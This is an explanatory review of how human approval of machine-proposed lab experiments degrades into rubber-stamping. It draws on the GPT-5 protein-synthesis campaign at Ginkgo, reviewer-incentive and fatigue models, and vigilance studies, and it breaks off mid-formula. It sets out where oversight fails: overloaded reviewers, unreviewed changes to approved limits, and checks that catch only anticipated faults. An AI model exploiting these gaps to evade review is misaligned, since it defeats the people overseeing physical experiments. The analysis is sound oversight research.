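# Reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping when people approve large numbers of machine-proposed experiments

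## What the human reviewer is asked to approve, and when approval becomes a formality

In an AI-guided laboratory, which researchers often call a self-driving laboratory, software proposes experiments and robots usually run them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery, and describes the cycle these laboratories repeat. The software predicts what untried experiments would show and selects some to run. Robots carry these out, instruments measure the results, and the software updates its predictions and selects again.

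Laboratories have mostly kept a person in this cycle. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), automation has taken over the execution of experiments, but a human still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and scientifically informative. The paper advocates having software make that decision too. Human review works as long as proposals arrive no faster than a person can read them. Software can produce them much faster, and reviewers may then keep approving proposals without reading them.

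A laboratory can ask a reviewer to approve a single proposal, a batch or a campaign. A single proposal is one experiment, with its materials, quantities and conditions. A batch is a group of proposals covered by one decision. A campaign is a series of experiments with one aim, and the reviewer examines its aim, limits, hazards and stopping rules once, at length, instead of approving each experiment.

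Reviewers can inspect every experiment before approving a proposal or a batch, but they often can't do so before approving a campaign, because the software will choose later experiments based on the results of earlier ones. They are then approving limits on which experiments the software may run, and have to trust that something enforces those limits.

Approval should catch physical hazards. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, warns that a language model can write a protocol that is correct as code but still produces a toxic by-product, sets off a runaway reaction or drives a robot into other equipment. Possible damage to equipment can justify caution even when nobody is in danger. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an unacceptable risk at national facilities that many research groups share, partly because a failure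 at an experimental station is so expensive. Approval should also stop experiments that waste scarce material or cannot answer their question. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models* that two explanations may predict the same reading on the chosen instrument, in which case taking more samples cannot tell them apart. Finally, approval should catch misuse. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) raises the concern that a customer of a commercial laboratory with remote access can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another.

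A fault can also be isolated to one proposal or shared by many proposals in a campaign because of a common cause, such as a mislabelled stock solution or a wrong assumption in the software. Someone who reads every proposal has many chances to notice a shared fault but only one chance to notice each isolated fault. A campaign reviewer may find the cause of a shared fault directly, but can't catch an isolated fault in an experiment that nobody has designed yet.

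### The volume of proposals in one real case

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, with no living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes for the mixture, and robots dispensed them, incubated them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the data to design the next round. The best recipe reduced the cost of a gram of protein from $698, the previous record, to $422.

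OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports six rounds, 580 plates and more than 36,000 different recipes. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 wells, and each plate in this work held four copies of 78 recipes, plus controls. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper on the same work by Smith, Wong and colleagues, repeats those totals in its discussion, but its results section reports 480 plates and 29,527 recipes that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds. The trade publication Research & Development World also reports 480 plates. The larger totals seem to cover everything the team ran. Based on those totals, a reviewer who spends one minute on each decision needs the following time.

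| What one decision covers | Decisions | Reviewing time | Recipes per one-minute decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reaction recipe | 36,000 | 600 hours | 1 |
| One plate | 580 | 9 hours 40 minutes | up to 78 |
| One round | 6 | 6 minutes | about 6,000 |

The smaller totals would shorten the first two times by less than a fifth.

Six hundred hours is fifteen working weeks, and the project lasted six months, so one person could in principle have read every recipe. That would have been most of the person's job for the period, for one project on one test protein. The load was also uneven, with more than 15,000 recipes in the last three rounds, which took two months. Approving by plate would reduce the work to little more than a day, but leave under a second per recipe. Approving a whole round in one minute would mean reading a hundred recipes a second, which nobody can do, so the reviewer could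 only be approving something else, such as the list of permitted chemicals. Spending a full working day on each round would take 48 hours in total, or 8% of the time needed to review every recipe individually.

Human work in the laboratory consisted mainly of preparing, loading and unloading materials. Before any plate ran, a validation program checked whether the design used available reagents, permitted volumes and the required layout. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. Ginkgo staff wrote the robots' instructions, and GPT-5 wrote only the recipes. People made decisions about the campaign between rounds, when they changed stock solutions, bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested and gave it new tools and data.

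Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, which the team found only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells held more liquid than the specification allowed. In the other, a unit-conversion error in GPT-5's code left only glucose and ribose in every well, and the plate made no protein. A biochemist would very probably have caught the second flaw before the run, because it was visible in any one of the plate's recipes. Catching the first required adding up volumes, which software does better, and Smith and colleagues later added a check for it. Both faults ran through the whole plate, so reading one recipe per plate might have worked nearly as well as reading them all. Missing these flaws only wasted reagents, but a flaw that made a reaction dangerous would need to be caught before the run.

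### Telling a careful reviewer from a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamping means approving proposals regardless of their content, so that faulty ones pass about as often as sound ones. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faulty proposals that a reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops by mistake. Sound proposals pass at the rate 1 − *r* and faulty ones at 1 − *d*, so the gap between the two approval rates is *d* − *r*. This gap is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer and about zero for a rubber stamp.

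Laboratories can easily record the overall approval rate, and it is tempting to read a high one as a sign of inattention. It proves nothing of the kind. If *f* is the share of proposals that are faulty, then

approval rate = 1 − [*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *r*].

That is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three invented reviewers who each see 1,000 proposals and approve 97% of them.

| Reviewer | Faulty proposals among the 1,000 | Faulty ones stopped | Sound ones stopped | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Gap |
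|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| C | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

Reviewer A makes no mistakes, B lets most faults through, and C's decisions are no better than chance, yet their approval logs look the same. In the protein work, so few faults were known that a perfect reviewer would have approved 478 of the 480 plates, or 99.6%, while someone who approved everything without opening a file would have approved 100%. A laboratory can tell such reviewers apart only if it knows which proposals were faulty, either from what happened later or because it planted some faults itself.

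The definition describes behaviour and leaves the cause open. Fatigue is one cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, and they stress that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Speed can have the same effect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene among the ways such systems fail. A fresh and conscientious reviewer who cannot follow the proposals will also approve good and bad ones alike. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes understanding the condition for meaningful approval. It concerns AI research rather than chemistry, but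 the point seems to carry over. Fewer and longer reviews would help a tired expert a good deal, but would do less for an expert who cannot follow the proposal.

### Why hospital alerts are an imperfect comparison

Much of the evidence on how people respond to long runs of machine prompts comes from hospitals. Prescribing software interrupts a clinician with a warning, for example that two drugs interact. The clinician can change the order or dismiss the warning and proceed, which is called an alert override. Clinicians often override these warnings, so one might expect laboratory reviewers to behave the same way.

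Overriding an alert, however, means rejecting the machine's advice, while approving a proposed experiment means accepting it. Hospital researchers use the term alert fatigue for a fall in appropriate responses to warnings when there are too many of them or too many are irrelevant. Clinicians learn that the machine is usually wrong. In the laboratory, reviewers learn that it is usually right, and the corresponding danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. More accurate warnings should therefore make clinicians more willing to heed them, while better proposals may make reviewers less willing to check them.

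A warning also appears only when a rule triggers it, whereas an approval queue holds every proposal, suspicious or not. The reviewer therefore has no hint about which proposals to examine closely.

In both settings, though, the easiest response lets the work proceed. The clinician wants the prescription to go through, the researcher wants the robots busy, and each can get this with one click. The two settings become closely alike when laboratory software flags a particular proposal as doubtful and a person must decide whether to run it anyway, because that is the same kind of alert clinicians receive.

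### Approval as the step from proposal to act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer AI design called "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. In research, it would consider many competing theories at once, estimate which experiments would best distinguish between them, and suggest some of those for humans to perform or simulate. Human approval carries unusual weight in this design because the system can only propose experiments, and a person must approve them before they are carried out.

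If that approval stops depending on content, people carry out the system's suggestions unchecked, and the separation between proposing and acting is only nominal. Bengio and colleagues recognize a version of this problem, since even a program that only answers questions affects the world through the people who act on its answers. They therefore want a further safeguard, in which the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed experiment would do harm and blocks the experiment if that probability exceeds a set threshold. This reduces the reliance on the human reviewer, though somebody still has to choose the threshold.

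### Three positions

Some researchers want human approval to stay close to the experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lays out a staged path from digital to physical research in which a person approves the protocol before anything physical happens, and holds that human authority matters more as systems move along the path. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* also prioritises human safeguards when digital plans become physical actions. The case for approving every experiment is that harm, some of it irreversible, happens in particular experiments, and that a person can see exactly what will run only just before it runs. Approving each experiment also makes a named person answerable for it. These arguments concern the stakes and do not establish that people reading thousands of proposals would find the bad ones. Even the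 first paper's staged path allows limited adaptation within a low-risk range that people have authorised in advance.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example of campaign review in Toronto, in which an AI agent ran measurements on a plate of 28 chemical samples. The agent drafted the limits of the campaign: its objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the samples it could use and the number of injections. A researcher approved these once and separately switched on execution. The agent then chose measurements without further sign-off, while software checked each submission against the limits. At one stage the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

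The limits were worth reviewing. In simulated reruns on the stored data, an agent with a tight budget typically measured the best sample at about the seventh injection. When the budget covered the whole plate, the agent worked through it in order and reached that sample at the 21st. This was a single run, so the result is only suggestive. Reviewing a campaign is also of little use if its terms can change afterwards without another review, as happened in this trial. About twenty minutes after approval, the researcher raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the record without further approval.

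A third camp wants automated checks to approve routine work and people to review the rest. Yang and colleagues distinguish the competence to propose an experiment from the authority to run it. In their view, low-risk work can proceed automatically, while the use of physical instruments can require explicit permission. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, think humans cannot approve every action of an AI agent. They favour human decisions at set points that depend on the risk, with batch review as one option. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an automated check that tests whether a command is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure and is physically feasible. For example, it blocks a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

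If checks had cleared 95% of the 36,000 protein recipes, a reviewer with 600 hours could have spent twenty minutes on each of the remaining 1,800, instead of one minute on each of the 36,000. But the other 34,200 would have run without human review, and checks catch only mistakes that someone anticipated. The overfilled plate passed validation because no rule yet covered that mistake. In Toronto, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, all for reasons such as a full queue, a duplicate request or a missing permission. Liu and colleagues point out that none of their checks tested whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

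## Mathematical models of a reviewer with limited attention

Reading a proposal takes effort whether or not the proposal contains a fault, and most do not. Let *f* again be the share of proposals that are faulty and *d* the reviewer's detection rate. Let *L* be the loss that stopping one faulty proposal avoids, and *c* the cost of reading one proposal. Reading pays only if

*f* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

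In the protein experiments at Ginkgo, two of the 480 plates had design flaws, so *f* was about 0.4%. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per plate and always spots such a flaw. That reviewer spends 240 minutes for every flaw found, so the reading is worthwhile only if a ruined plate is a bigger loss than 240 minutes of somebody's work. For a reviewer who spots half the flaws, the threshold is 480 minutes. Wasted reagents might be a smaller loss than that. An explosion would be a far bigger one, and reading would then be worthwhile even at much lower fault rates.

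Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) quotes a criterion that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. Under it, a factory inspects every incoming part if the defective share is above the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects none if the share is below that ratio. This is the inequality above with a detection rate of 100%.

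### When somebody else bears the loss

A reviewer's own incentive depends only on the part of *L* that falls on the reviewer. Suppose a flawed plate wastes 600 minutes of the laboratory's time, which makes it worthwhile for the laboratory to have someone spend a minute reading each plate. If only 60 of those 600 minutes fall on the reviewer, and the rest on colleagues who load the robots and try to interpret the data, the reviewer does better by approving plates unread, even when neither tired nor lazy. One argument for approving experiments one at a time is that it makes a named person answerable for each, which raises the reviewer's share of the loss.

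*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argued that users who ignore computer security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the direct losses it prevents. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then decide how hard to check the result. In its illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may hand over the task and check little, and the institution can end up worse off than it was without AI, even though everyone in the model is rational and unbiased. A small change in the worker's ability or the AI's can abruptly tip the worker's best choice from checking to not checking. If that carries over to laboratories, scrutiny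 could collapse after a modest improvement in the software, without a gradual decline to warn anyone.

A person may rationally accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that accepting the AI's answer is rational if its chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the effort of working the problem out, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If λ is a tenth of γ + β, someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should accept advice that is right 85% of the time.

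People seem to behave somewhat like this. The AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less closely depending on the perceived stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also described lapses they noticed only later, which a model of deliberate choice leaves out. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Yet they gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, so putting in less effort is not the same as deferring to the AI.

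### What happens as faults become rarer

So far reading has been all or nothing, whereas a real reviewer chooses how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The formula comes from search theory of the 1940s. A reviewer who minimises total expected cost should check only if the fault rate exceeds

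κ / (*L* − *R*),

where *R* is the cost of repairing a defect once found. With κ = 5 minutes, *L* = 600 and *R* = 10, this threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the fault rate, so a fault rate ten times the threshold justifies 11.5 minutes of checking.

Under this model, the reviewer responds to a lower software fault rate by checking less, so the share of drafts with an undetected defect stays at 0.85% until the software's own fault rate falls below that. This threshold depends heavily on how the losses are split. A reviewer who bears 60 of the 600 minutes lost has a threshold of 10% instead of 0.85%.

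Reviewers act on the fault rate they believe in, which may be wrong. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the software errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes of checking and repair per draft, but the total loss, including the extra defects, is 33.5 minutes higher. A reviewer who overestimates the fault rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI model checked nine figures in each business brief. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment tested one AI model working from stated costs, so it is at most weak evidence about human reviewers.

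A laboratory that wants to stop checking must therefore first establish that faults are rare enough. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below some value *f*, it needs about 3/*f* consecutive audits that find no faults. For the 0.85% threshold, that means 352 such audits of the same kind of work.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying reviewers to stay careful gets more expensive as the software improves. Suppose the software errs at rate *f*, and a reviewer earns a reward *W* for each correct result, catches a share *e* of the errors, and regards that effort as equivalent to losing *e*²/2 in pay. Extra effort changes the reward only when the software has made an error, so the reviewer's best choice is *e* = *f* × *W*. To keep the reviewer catching half of all errors, *W* must be 5 when the error rate is 10%, 50 when it is 1% and 500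 when it is 0.1%. Yin and colleagues show that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*f* for any scheme that is linear in the number of correct results, if the reviewer is risk-neutral. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy can slow this growth but can't stop it.

One proposed remedy is to plant faults at a known rate and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reviewers' incentive then depends on how many faults the employer plants rather than how many the software makes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones.

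Yin and colleagues build on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An organisation facing this problem might sensibly choose less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. It would also benefit from AI that fails on predictable kinds of task. If chemists know that the software is weak at unit conversions, for example, they can read only the proposals that involve them, where *f* is higher and reading is more likely to be worthwhile.

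Pay addresses only motivation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount, and most of the models above omit this limit.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a person who approves an AI coding agent's actions. Guard software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to the person. Turan assembled 125 actions, deliberately including many hard cases, and personally labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

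The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. At review number *n*, reliability is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, for example, the reviewer catches 98% of dangerous actions at the 26th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan tried a range of thresholds and found the following.

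| Capacity *C* | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending a larger share of actions for review reduces the danger let through at first, but increases it past a certain point as the reviewer tires.

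The curve follows from fatigue that Turan assumed and, as Turan acknowledges, nobody measured in people. Measurements of how detection changes with the number of earlier prompts have to come from other research on people approving agents' actions. A hand calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through a queue of 125 and *C* is 25, the formula's average reliability is 48%, so a reviewer who sees everything lets 52% of the danger through. Turan's simulation gave 57%. Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.6, which is no less plausible, reduces the 52% to 29%.

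The U shape also depends on the order of the queue. In this model, an extra review does harm only if it uses up some of the reviewer's capacity before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, any extra ones would go to the end of the queue, where the reviewer would still catch at least a fifth of the dangerous ones. Sending more actions for review could then never make the outcome worse. A laboratory with a night's worth of proposals can reorder them this way, but an agent that waits for an answer before each step can't.

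Turan's formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) reports error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks. The formula is pessimistic in leaving out recovery, so a lunch break or a night's sleep changes nothing. It also counts a five-second glance and a ten-minute reading as the same load.

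Turan credits earlier work on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. The tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called FALCON. Its simulated expert warms up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In sessions of 100 images of colon tissue, the expert's accuracy starts at 80% to 90%, peaks at 90% to 100% within the first ten images and eventually sinks towards 60% to 70%. Each session starts afresh, to represent overnight rest. On four image collections, software that tracked the expert's workload got better results than software that assumed the expert's performance was constant. The experts' errors were simulated in every case, so the results show that allowing for fatigue helps if people tire in the assumed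 way.

The idea of limited capacity comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). Its method, DeCCaF, divides suspected bank fraud cases among nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier, based on the cost of each kind of error and how many cases each analyst can handle. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The simulated analysts do not tire, so they are as accurate on their last case as on their first, and the software can't send them more than their quota.

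### 2,000 proposals and 600 minutes

Limited time and fatigue are easy to confuse because both seem to favour reviewing fewer proposals more carefully. To separate them, suppose software proposes 2,000 experiments for one campaign and the reviewer has 600 minutes. Under option A, the reviewer spends 18 seconds on each proposal. Under option B, the reviewer spends 200 minutes on a campaign review and then reads 100 randomly chosen proposals for 4 minutes each.

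Suppose the chance of spotting a fault within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/2). This is Lijo's search formula with an average finding time of two minutes, a figure invented for the example. Under option A, the reviewer stops 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%, of isolated faults. Under option B, the reviewer spots 86% of the faults in the proposals they read, but they read only 5% of all proposals, so they stop about 4% of isolated faults.

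Option A does better because this curve is steepest at the start. The first 18 seconds of reading reveal 14% of faults, while the last 18 seconds of a four-minute reading add only 2 percentage points. With any curve of this shape, a reviewer stops the most isolated faults by spreading the time evenly over all the proposals.

A shared fault is different, because seeing it once may be enough to stop the campaign and correct the cause. If a share *q* of proposals carries the fault and the reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of spotting it at least once is

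1 − (1 − *qd*)^*n*.

Each reading reveals the fault with probability *qd*, since the proposal must carry the fault and the reviewer must notice it. The chance that all *n* readings fail to reveal it is (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. For a fault in 5% of proposals, option B's sample has a 98.8% chance of revealing it. Option A is practically certain to reveal it, because 100 of the 2,000 proposals carry the fault and the reviewer glances at every one. On this curve, option A is more likely than the sample to reveal either kind of fault.

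The model can also include a start-up time. A reviewer might need a minute to open a proposal, recall what the reagents do and work out what the experiment is for, and can't see any fault during that minute. After that, detection follows the same curve.

| | Isolated faults stopped | Chance of revealing a shared fault in 5% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, no start-up time | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
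| Option B's sample, no start-up time | 4.3% | 98.8% |
| Option A, one-minute start-up | 0% | 0% |
| Option B's sample, one-minute start-up | 3.9% | 98.1% |

Option A now achieves nothing, because every reading ends before the reviewer understands the proposal. Option B's sample loses very little. These figures exclude what the reviewer finds during the 200 minutes of campaign review.

Studies of visual inspection give the basic curve some support. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) used a random-search model of human inspectors to balance the cost of time against the cost of errors. See and colleagues report that a model combining search with a decision step predicted inspectors' performance well, with correlations above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets. The people in these studies were looking for visible defects or threats. Someone reading a chemical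 protocol has to understand it as well as scan it, so a start-up time seems likely, though its length is a guess.

The sampling formula assumes that detections are independent, so missing the fault in one proposal makes the reviewer no more likely to miss it in the next. But a reviewer who doesn't know that two reagents react badly will miss the problem in the first proposal and in the fiftieth. In the extreme case, a 78% detection rate means that 78% of reviewers always recognise the fault and the rest never do. The chance that option B's sample reveals it then falls from 98% to 77%, and a larger sample would hardly help. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, points out a similar problem in disease inspection, where such calculations usually treat a test's sensitivity as fixed although light infections are harder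 to detect than heavy ones.

Sampling from a limited number of proposals also breaks independence, but this only makes the formula above slightly overestimate the sample needed. Brunner calculates that a perfect test must cover 25 animals in a consignment of 100 to have a 95% chance of finding an infection that affects 10% of them. The formula gives 29.

### When coarser review wins

Limited time is not enough by itself to favour coarser review. In the example, the reviewer had the same 600 minutes before start-up time was added to the model, and reading everything briefly was still the better use of them.

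Start-up time is one such condition, and even a short one is enough. With 18 seconds per proposal, option B's sample stops more isolated faults once start-up time exceeds about 13 seconds. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, discuss a 1984 result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Useful information must then bring increasing returns over some range, as reading does once the reviewer is past the first minute. But the result has exceptions, and Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that returns diminish throughout under one natural measure of the amount of information. Theory can't settle whether brief readings of proposals are worthless, so a laboratory would have to time its own reviewers on proposals with known faults.

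Start-up time is also a reason to read fewer proposals more carefully, but that alone doesn't justify campaign review. With a one-minute start-up, a reviewer who spends all 600 minutes looking for isolated faults does best by reading about 220 proposals for 2.7 minutes each. This stops 6.4% of those faults, compared with 3.9% for option B's sample.

Fatigue can also favor reading fewer proposals for longer, if it grows with the number of decisions. In the example without start-up time, Turan's formula with *C* = 50 reduces Option A's share of isolated faults stopped from 14% to 3.2%, because A requires 2,000 decisions, nearly all of them at the floor of 0.2. Option B's sample requires only 100 decisions, so its share drops from 4.3% to 3.3%, which makes the two options about equal. If fatigue grows with minutes worked instead, Option B gains no such advantage, because both options take ten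 hours.

Option A is less likely to reveal a shared fault if a reviewer's misses repeat across similar proposals. It was nearly certain to reveal one because the reviewer had 100 separate chances to notice it. If a reviewer who overlooks the fault in one 18-second glance overlooks it in all of them, 100 glances are no better than one, and option A reveals the fault 14% of the time. Under the same assumption, the four-minute readings in option B reveal it 86% of the time. Checking the common cause directly might do better than either. For animal shipments, Brunner proposes testing the water that all the animals share, so that one sample covers the whole consignment. The laboratory equivalent would be to test the stock solution, or the code that converts the units.

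Some faults are visible only in the whole campaign. Each experiment may be sound while the series uses up an irreplaceable sample or cannot distinguish the two explanations it is supposed to test. Someone reading proposals one at a time has a detection rate of zero for such faults, however long each reading lasts, because finding them requires examining the campaign's aim and limits. In the example with a one-minute start-up, the reviewer could instead use the 200 minutes that option B spends on campaign review to read another 50 proposals for four minutes each. That would stop about 2% of the isolated faults, which is less than one fault if the campaign contains 40. Campaign review is worth the time only if it prevents more harm than that on average.

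## Experiments on long series of checks and rare faults

Turan's simulated reviewer gets worse with every extra proposal past a fixed number. Real reviewers may miss more faults because they have been watching for too long, have stopped expecting faults because they are rare, or have made too many decisions. People tend to call all of these fatigue, but the remedies differ. A break might help someone who has been watching for too long, but it doesn't change how rare faults are.

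### Time on task

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why the Royal Air Force's airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock test Mackworth built to imitate the job. A pointer moved around a blank face in regular steps, and the observer had to notice its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

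*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines. One theory is that close attention uses up a limited mental resource, and some experiments support this by finding a steeper decline on harder tasks and after lost sleep. The rival theory is that the task is too dull, so the mind drifts to other things. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes do worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. If the first theory is right, a laboratory should make sessions shorter and proposals easier to read, but if boredom is the cause, making proposals easier to read might make reviews worse. Hemmerich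 and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance held up only at a medium workload, which would reconcile the two theories, but later work has not always reproduced this result.

The clock test may also differ too much from approving experiments for its results to carry over, because Mackworth's double jump was over in an instant, while a proposal stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view.

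The largest test in real working conditions was in breast screening in England, where two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40 women. If readers become less alert towards the end of a batch, two readers who follow the same order will be less alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, therefore randomised whether the second reader followed the first reader's order or reversed it. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval rules out a gain that large.

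An exploratory analysis of the same data suggests why. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first, but the share of women the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decline might have set in later. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, joined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. Detection still did not fall significantly. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

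The lack of a significant fall does not rule out a small one. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, which compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found over 200 cases, with a confidence interval from 21% fewer to 3% more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which reported a 5% fall over the first 100 cases. But their own estimate compounds to a 4% fall over 100 cases, so the two results may be closer than the conclusions suggest.

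Even a 21% fall would be much milder than the eventual 80% fall that Turan assumed. The mammogram readers had advantages that a laboratory reviewer may lack. They each read at least 5,000 cases a year, set their own pace and choose their own breaks. Pace seems to matter, judging by a study of airport baggage screeners. Those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks spotted as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, but detection declined over time when the images came quickly.

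*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports had major discrepancies in 2% of cases in the last two hours and 1% earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies in long shifts and towards the end of shifts. These studies compared different cases at different hours, without randomisation, but they support a limit on daily hours better than they support a compulsory break every half-hour.

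### Rare faults and the reviewer's threshold

Cancer was equally rare at the start and end of a mammogram session, so comparing the two does not measure the effect of rarity. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested that effect in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later experiments that found it even in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

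*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. Flawed experiments can be about as rare, since the share of flawed plates at Ginkgo is close to that rate.

Signal detection theory explains how rarity can cause misses even when people see as well as before. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer a certain feeling of suspicion, which can be written as a number. Sound proposals score 0 on average and faulty ones score higher, but both vary, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer stops every proposal that scores above some threshold *t*. If both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

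detection rate = Φ(*d′* − *t*) and false rejection rate = Φ(−*t*).

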